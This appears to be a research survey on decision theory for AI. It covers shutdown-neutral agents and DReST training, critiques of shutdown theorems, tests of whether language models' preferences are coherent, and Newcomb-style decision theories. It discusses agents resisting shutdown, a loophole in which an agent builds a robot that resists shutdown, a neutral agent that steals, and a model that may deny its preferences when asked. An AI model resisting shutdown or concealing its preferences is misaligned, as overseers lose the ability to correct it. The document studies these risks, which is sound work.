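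The same column-by-column reasoning misled the smoker who wanted to live past 75, because quitting made the better column more likely. Thornley points out that neither column is better for the neutral agent. It doesn't prefer two paperclips and a late shutdown to one paperclip and an early one, so it loses nothing it cares about when the early-shutdown column becomes more likely.

The argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at one or more trajectory lengths and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since the agent could have spent the same effort making paperclips. One exception is an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the shutdown button, but having several independent ways to shut it down should deal with that.

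A more troubling exception arises if resisting successfully would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips later. Resisting then yields 0 in the early column and 10 in the late one, against 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown, and neutrality doesn't determine which the agent will choose. Thornley replies that resisting feebly and surviving would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. This is plausible for Thornley's numbers, but it depends on what the agent believes about itself, which developers may not know.

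Neutrality also doesn't determine whether the agent will invest, giving up $1 now for $3 later, because investing is worse if shutdown comes early. With further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule under which the agent adds up the expected utilities for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Investing then scores 0 + 3 and not investing scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save money but would see no point in trying to live longer.

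An agent that follows this rule can rank any two options that leave the same lengths possible. Thornley expects it to face only such choices after training, so its preferences will look complete in use. They will also violate independence, which Thornley admits creates a loophole. Before a coin toss, the agent may gain by building a robot that will resist shutdown only if the coin lands heads, since this improves the average result among its long runs. It wouldn't choose to resist after seeing the coin. In Thornley's example, a cost of $1 is enough to stop the agent from building the robot.

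### Rewarding variety

An agent trained in the usual way would learn to prefer longer runs, because they offer more reward. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* introduced a different reward scheme, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), and tested it on simple agents. The agent plays the same game many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

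reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a round of that length.

Dividing by m means that a long round with many coins gives no more reward than a short one with few. The first factor discourages repeating the same length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, choosing the same length in the second round as in the first multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that could remember its earlier choices would alternate between the lengths, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as many coins as it can in either.

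Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents on 976 small grids containing coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown, then tested them on 200 new grids. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins an agent collects, given the episode length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how evenly the agent chooses between episode lengths, and equals 1 for an even split between two lengths.

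| Learning algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

A new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, reports experiments on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered a short run and a long run, with a better and a worse result for each. On 500 new prompts of this type, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never picked the worse results.

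Another 500 prompts tested whether the models had become neutral in Thornley's sense. These prompts offered lotteries instead of certain results, and the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. Doing so always raised its expected score.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
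| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training prompts contained no lotteries, so something the models learned carried over to a new kind of choice, in the direction Thornley's theory predicts. But a neutral agent would never give up score to influence shutdown, and a Qwen model that sampled its answers would still do so about three times in ten. It is also unclear whether both models learned neutrality. In control tests, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when that improved its score at every length, as a neutral agent should. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even then, and may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown, regardless of their effect on its score.

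### Putting the instruction first

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon keep the agent's interest in the future but drop continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely large differences in value. They begin with an agent whose utility is the sum of two parts, one for the task and one for shutdown. If the shutdown part is fixed, the agent will favour either shutting down or staying on, regardless of what its user wants. They therefore let the shutdown part depend on the user's instruction, so that shutting down is better after "shut down" and staying on is better after "don't shut down".

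Any fixed penalty for disobeying will still fail if the task is valuable enough. An agent that loses 100 units of utility for evading shutdown will evade it to complete a task worth 1,000. Benavoli and colleagues solve this with lexicographic utilities, which work like alphabetical order. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

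This has the same structure and weakness as the preferences of someone who always chooses the higher chance of survival and considers money only to break ties. If almost every action slightly changes the probability that the agent will obey some later instruction, the task will hardly ever affect its choices. A designer could avoid this by applying the rule only to instructions already given, but the agent could then have a reason to stop its user from giving new ones, since it could finish its task without disobeying. To remove that reason, the designer would have to count such interference as disobedience too.

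Benavoli and colleagues also argue for allowing incomplete preferences, but in people rather than in the AI. An AI that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to defer to the user, but that reason is weaker if the user seems irrational. People who have to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different days, which looks irrational to a system that assumes their preferences are complete. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the options.

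### Do the theorems point to catastrophe?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether such theorems support the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could switch it off. Thorstad accepts the proof of Thornley's first theorem but thinks the theorem describes the wrong situation. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat disgusting things, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

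A shutdown request is evidence that something is about to go wrong, which may make continuing look worse to the agent. And an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it has defied a request, so it violates the third of Thornley's six assumptions. To get from the theorem to a catastrophe, one must also assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an agent that always does what we want, but Thorstad considers this far too weak to imply a catastrophe, since an agent can sometimes disobey, as a dog does, without being dangerous.

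Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which implies that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Swapping rewards between states the agent has never visited turns each such function that favours shutdown into others that fit the training but don't favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

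These objections succeed against anyone who treats the theorems as predictions of disaster. They are weaker against Thornley's proposal, which is meant as a safeguard in case an agent's other preferences turn out badly. The paperclip agent would learn from a shutdown request only that people want fewer paperclips, and it doesn't care what people want. Developers can reasonably give something up to protect against an agent like that even if they think it unlikely, but how much they should give up depends on how likely it is.

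### The price of neutrality

Thorstad thinks neutral agents give up a lot of value. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. The neutral agent would still get the maximum usefulness score of 1, because the score depends only on how much it collects relative to what was possible at the length it chose. The DReST agents' higher usefulness scores on the test grids therefore don't answer Thorstad's objection, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

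Thornley's theory offers a partial reply. The neutral agent chooses at random only when its action determines how long it will run, and Thornley expects that to be rare outside training, where the agent would invest and plan much as other agents do. But it would still ignore how its actions affect the chance of shutdown, which can lose its user money. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or steal $2. It will make another $100 if it is still running afterwards, and the probability of that is 0.99 if it works and 0.01 if it steals. Working is worth $100 to the user on average and stealing $3, yet the neutral agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether the agent shuts down early or late.

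Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law as well as money. This remedy works if someone notices the theft and the damage is reversible. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents to be neutral when outcomes are uncertain, and to measure how much the agents achieve in total, whatever the length of the run.

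## Do today's language models satisfy the axioms?

According to coherence arguments, capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and researchers have begun to test how far language models satisfy them. When researchers average a model's answers over different ways of asking the same question, the model rarely shows cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Single answers are less consistent, and preferences inferred from one kind of question often don't predict what the model does in other situations.

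### How to measure a model's preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The predicted probability that the language model chooses x over y is

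P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y and both spreads are 1, the probability is about 0.76. The spreads make it possible to fit utilities to answers that are not perfectly consistent.

A formula with so many adjustable numbers can fit a list of answers even if they don't reflect stable preferences. Researchers therefore hold back some of the comparisons, fit the utilities to the rest, and count how many of the held-back choices the utilities predict. If a model chooses a parrot over a pen and a pen over a stamp, the fitted utilities should predict that it will choose the parrot over the stamp. If it chooses the stamp instead, no utilities can predict all three choices.

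### Larger models look more coherent

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, they valued a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election at roughly the average of their values for individual Democratic candidates winning. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

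Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the same kind of forced choice and concluded that earlier researchers may have overstated how coherent the models were. Models that had time to reason were less incoherent than models that answered at once.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether inconsistent answers are just noise around a single ranking. If they were, and the noise were of the same kind for every option, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this condition on every dataset, more often than such a ranking could explain.

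This doesn't quite refute the Thurstonian fit, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A and B have utilities of 2 and 1 with no spread, while C has a utility of 0 and a spread of 10. Then the model always chooses A over B but chooses A over C only 58% of the time, so a single ranking with uneven noise can violate the condition too.

Completeness is harder to test than transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues count a model's preferences as more complete when it chooses more decisively and consistently. But a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. To detect such a gap in its preferences, researchers would also have to use Thornley's test, which slightly improves one option.

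### Testing the four axioms one by one

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, designed a separate test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

| Axiom | Test | A model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question twice, swapping the options. | It chooses the same option both times. |
| Transitivity | Ask for all three choices among three options, such as a lie that saves a life, a silence that costs one and a truth that costs one. | The choices do not form a cycle. |
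| Continuity | Offer $20 for sure or a lottery between $30 and $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. | It switches between them only once. |
| Independence | Offer two lotteries, then mix each with the same third lottery. | Its choice stays the same. |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more than models that answered immediately, which often violated them. This difference held across model families and sizes. Steering a model towards an emotion such as fear or anger modestly lowered its compliance score.

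In the tests of continuity and independence, the model's instructions were to maximise its money. A model can pass these tests by doing the arithmetic correctly, so they show whether it can pursue a given goal consistently, but not whether it has preferences of its own that satisfy the axioms.

Even without such an instruction, a model's answer may reflect a guess about what the questioner wants. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote several paragraphs about whether to answer "Indifferent", because it can't receive money, or $30, because the user probably expected it to pick the larger sum. It then chose the $30.

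The same model was open to a simple money pump. When asked separately for its highest buying price and lowest selling price for small items such as a mug or a notebook, it gave averages of $7.89 and $5.17. An agent that acted on both prices would lose an average of $2.72 each time it bought an item and sold it back. People usually make the opposite error and ask more for things they own than they would pay for them.

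### The order of the options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of risk). The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each answered with a single token, the unit of text that language models produce.

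All twelve models preferred investments with higher returns and lower risk. On transitivity, where 1 is a perfect score, eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Buchanan and Foster then described each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. This is the expected value of a quadratic utility function. The estimates of β ran from 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Given a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, the formula predicts that Ministral will favour the first and Qwen the second.

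The models did much worse when only the presentation changed. A model offered two identical investments with different labels should choose each about half the time, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 out of 1. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse also changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. This violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Favouring one of two identical investments does no harm, but the same habit can determine a close choice between different ones.

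Buchanan and Foster corrected for this habit by averaging over both orders before they tested transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that averaging can create a ranking that isn't in the original answers. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, which make 21 pairs. They presented the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices.

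Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) fitted a single ranking of the principles, compared with about one in 400 expected if every choice were a coin toss. But the preferences were often weak. When Wasson and colleagues required the model to give the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 90% in every pair, only 8 sets (13%) passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, the swap moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

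After averaging over severity and order, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and their rankings looked alike. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen. The numbers are probabilities of choosing the first option named:

| Choice | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
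| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the original order the model tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. The reversed order produces a cycle in the opposite direction. The averages rank A first, B second and C third.

Averaging over the order of the options is reasonable if the order adds a fixed bias to a stable preference. But a model in use sees the options in only one order, so its behaviour may be less coherent than its averaged answers. Both studies also relied on answers given without reasoning, which Tak and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues found to be less coherent than answers given with it.

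### Do the preferences motivate anything?

People usually try harder for things they want more. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether the same is true of seven language models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first repeated the utility measurement. Each model chose between outcomes in four domains. Three involved saving people of various religions, people of various countries, or animals of various species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain.

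Some of those choices were easy to predict. The outcomes about saving lives differed in how many people were saved, for example from 1 to 1,000, and the models almost always gave more utility to saving more members of the same group. But accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which involved no such numbers.

Zhou and Ackerman then set the models four writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which were not told which outcome was at stake, compared each pair of pieces in both orders.

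If the models wanted the outcomes they had ranked highly, they should have written better when working for those outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, excluding ties, which is about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

The judges could detect differences in quality, and the models could produce them, as three other comparisons show:

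| Comparison | Side whose wins are counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an appeal to make a strong effort | With | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed measurable features of the text. For example, it made incident reports about 66 words longer. None of these features differed reliably between preferred and dispreferred outcomes.

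Equal effort doesn't by itself prove that the models had no preference. Fitted utilities have no natural zero, so an outcome near the bottom of the ranking, such as saving one person, may still be good. An expected utility maximiser with no aversion to effort would write its best essay to save one person, and could do no better to save a thousand. But it would write a better essay to save a thousand people than to win a competition with nothing at stake, and the models didn't. The models also weren't already doing their best, since the appeal for effort improved their work.

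The models probably did not ignore the sponsor, even though the prompt told them to focus on the task and not to mention the funding, because the quality of their work dropped when the outcomes were harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that specific training rather than a general tendency to work for preferred outcomes.

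They also checked whether the differences in utility were too small to matter. Larger differences did not lead to larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the result. They left out the leading models because of cost, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a desire that drives behaviour in general. If so, an objectionable ranking may be less dangerous than it looks, though it could still matter when a model gives advice. They cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

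A model's choices in one setting may not predict its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from models' answers with their choices in the last round of economic games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The inferred preferences were most consistently wrong in predicting the models' own payoffs. Their accuracy in predicting the effects on partners and the environment varied by game and model.

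### Tests that need no answer key

Most tests of a language model need someone to supply the correct answers. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes instead asking a model many related questions and using the conditions in a representation theorem to check the answers against one another. These conditions are necessary and sufficient, so if the answers meet them, no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational by the theorem's standard.

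For credences, Andrews uses de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books. Suppose a model gives probabilities p(E₁), …, p(Eₙ) to n events. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy a bet at the model's price and negative to sell one. The bettor's profit is

Π = b₁(1[E₁] − p(E₁)) + … + bₙ(1[Eₙ] − p(Eₙ)),

where 1[E] is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model's incoherence, L(p), is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. It is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent.

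For example, suppose a model gives tomorrow's weather these probabilities, and rain and snow can't both happen:

- rain: 0.50
- snow: 0.20
- rain or snow: 0.55

The bettor sells the model a $1 ticket on rain and a $1 ticket on snow, for 70 cents in total, and buys a $1 ticket on "rain or snow" for 55 cents. The third ticket pays the bettor whatever the bettor owes on the first two, so the bettor keeps 15 cents in any weather. The stakes add up to $3, so the profit as a fraction of the stakes is 0.15 / 3 = 0.05.

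No other bets guarantee more, because the probabilities 0.45, 0.15 and 0.60 are coherent and each differs from the original by only 0.05. In general, L(p) is the smallest number such that the probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most that amount.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) instead treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test, because a bettor can increase any guaranteed profit by raising the stakes. It looks for three kinds of error: giving different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, giving an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, and giving an event and its opposite probabilities that don't sum to 1. Andrews limits the total stake, which makes it possible to compare how serious the errors are.

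In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this measure to forecasts about events drawn from stock returns. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

Andrews also cites a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who observed that one can construct Dutch books and money pumps directly from language models' incoherent answers. Another 2025 study, by Paleka and colleagues, found large violations even in models that reasoned at length. More consistent forecasters in that study also tended to be more accurate. But coherence alone doesn't make a forecast good, since a model that treated every possible combination of events as equally likely would be perfectly coherent but almost useless.

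Preferences have a similar test, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. If a model buys basket X when it could have afforded basket Y, it shouldn't later buy Y when X would have cost less. If its purchases never break this rule, even through a chain of such comparisons, some utility function fits them all. In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 problems of this sort about risk, time, food and sharing with others. On an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, it averaged above 0.997 in each domain, better than people in comparable experiments. But the problems involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which left few opportunities for inconsistency.

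A model can pass both tests and still fail to act on its own credences. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which the probabilities models stated did not fully explain their decisions. Echenique and Saito's test of choices between money payoffs could detect this mismatch, but Andrews knows of no one who has applied it to a language model.

Anyone running these tests must also decide which answers should agree with one another. Language models can play different characters, and a cautious investor and a gambler need not make the same choices. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and counting it as an error if the model answers differently when only the wording changes.

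### Coherent but bad preferences

Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims. Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to work out how GPT-4o trades off lives in different countries. Its choices implied that it would give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. These exchange rates come from averaged answers to forced choices, so they may not describe what GPT-4o would do in any particular situation.

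Developers can change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of US citizens, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside its training. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 (8B) to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be averse to it. They set β at 0.0001 for the first and 0.0045 for the second, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new choices. Both versions scored above 0.95 on transitivity.

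## Why might advanced AI need a better decision theory?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers choices between lotteries, but an agent chooses between actions. To apply the theorem, the agent must first work out which lottery each action amounts to, and the axioms don't specify how. Savage avoided the problem by assuming that actions do not affect the state of the world. It is unclear how to apply that assumption when someone has predicted the agent's choice, or when a copy of the agent will choose the same way.

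People seldom face reliable predictions of their choices, but anyone who has a program's code can run a copy to predict what the program will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, therefore argued that advanced AI needs a better decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual version. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

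| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals dollars. With probabilities conditional on the choice, the expected utilities are:

- One box: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000
- Both boxes: (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

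But the million is either already in the box or not, and the agent's choice can't change that. If the agent assigns probability p to the box being full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

In the first calculation, taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Both calculations maximise expected utility and differ only in the probabilities they use.

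Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the act, as in Jeffrey's formula, so an evidential agent takes one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause, so a causal agent takes both. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call the causal theory the academic standard and describe the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for applying it. In this method, one draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action directly, and follows the remaining arrows forward. No arrow leads from the action to the earlier prediction, so the prediction stays the same.

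In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory. A functional agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. If the predictor made its prediction by running the same function, a different output would have meant a different prediction, so the functional agent takes one box.

The theories also differ on two other problems. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town.

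| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | don't smoke | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | don't pay | don't pay | pay |

On the usual reading of the smoking lesion problem, the evidential agent avoids smoking, though smoking is harmless, because it would be evidence of having the harmful lesion. Some of the theory's defenders answer that an agent who has already noticed its own craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, and so may smoke. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, the hitchhiker is already safe when asked to pay, so paying neither causes the rescue nor provides evidence about it. Causal and evidential agents would therefore refuse to pay, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert.

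Defenders of the causal theory accept that one-boxers usually end up richer, but argue that the predictor rewards people for being a certain kind of agent, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes still does better by taking both. The dispute is partly about how to score a decision theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes that researchers often leave their scoring method implicit, and suggests comparing what would happen if education or policy made a whole population follow each theory. It then proposes a new theory, in which agents choose the option that would give them the most utility according to their own subjective model, and shows that this theory scores best under certain assumptions.

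With such a measure, timing matters, because a theory can affect what goes into the boxes only if people adopt it before the predictor studies them. AI developers usually design an agent before anyone predicts what it will do, and in that position even a causal decision theorist would want to build a one-boxer.

### Blackmail and copies

Soares and Fallenstein argue against the evidential theory with the example of an AI that trades shares. The AI gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has read the AI's code, can predict its actions perfectly, and knows whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends the AI a message that explains the whole scheme and asks for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse.

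An evidential agent that receives the message pays. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and given that it refuses, there is one and it loses $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and being known to pay is very expensive:

| Agent | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
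| Refuses | nothing | $150 million | $0.6 million |

A causal agent refuses, but a different threat works on it. This time the researcher has written a virus that, once released, will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if the agent is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so the causal agent pays. The researcher knows this from reading the agent's code, and so releases the virus. The researcher would not have released it against an agent that refuses to pay.

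The causal theory also does badly with copies. Two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. A causal agent therefore defects, and so does its copy, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. The calculation treats the copy's move as independent of the agent's, but identical programs in identical situations must make the same move.

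Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists consider defection rational even here. They also answer the objection that perfect copies and predictors are rare. If the other player makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. An AI would be in a similar position if its programmers could predict its behavior with 90% accuracy.

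The blackmail examples assume that the researcher is completely honest about the extortion scheme. Cases involving copies of an AI are more realistic, because companies already run many instances of the same model.

### Why the agent might not repair itself

A capable AI might notice these losses and change its own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would do so only in part. A causal agent that expects to be copied before a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy will rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it won't, because it treats the copy's decision about rewriting as independent of its own. The agent has the same preferences and maximises expected utility in both cases, but it believes its choice affects the copy only if it chooses before the copying.

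This leaves a weakness that others can exploit. Suppose the researcher with the virus has stolen the agent's original code, and the agent can then make itself unable to pay. If it did so, the researcher would have predicted this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal agent regards the researcher's prediction as fixed. If the researcher has predicted that it will refuse, it is safe anyway. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus is coming and it needs to be able to pay. An agent certain that the researcher has predicted payment would give up $49 million to keep its ability to pay.

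### Choosing a policy and choosing an output

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two changes that would prevent these losses. The first is to have the agent choose a policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might make, instead of choosing an action after making the observation. The researcher decides what to do by working out how the agent would react to the virus, and the agent's policy determines that reaction. The policy "refuse if the virus appears" therefore keeps the virus from appearing. An agent that picks the best policy in advance refuses even when it sees the virus, although refusing looks perverse at that moment.

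The second change is to suppose that the agent's algorithm, not just its body or hardware, had produced a different output. In the game against a copy, the agent compares a world in which both programs cooperate with one in which both defect, and chooses the first even if it cares only about its own winnings. The same reasoning works for the case of the researcher with the stolen code, because the original program and the present agent run the same algorithm.

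In 2009 Dai combined the two ideas in updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Those probabilities behave like fixed weights on possible worlds. This fits a suggestion Dai made the same year, that probabilities might measure how much one cares about each world.

Nobody has stated the second idea precisely. A deterministic program has only one possible output in a given situation, so supposing that it produced a different one means supposing something mathematically impossible. The evidential theory has a related difficulty, since conditioning on an action with probability zero is undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't help much. If an agent would take the best action only after a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, then taking that action is evidence of damage, so the agent may avoid it.

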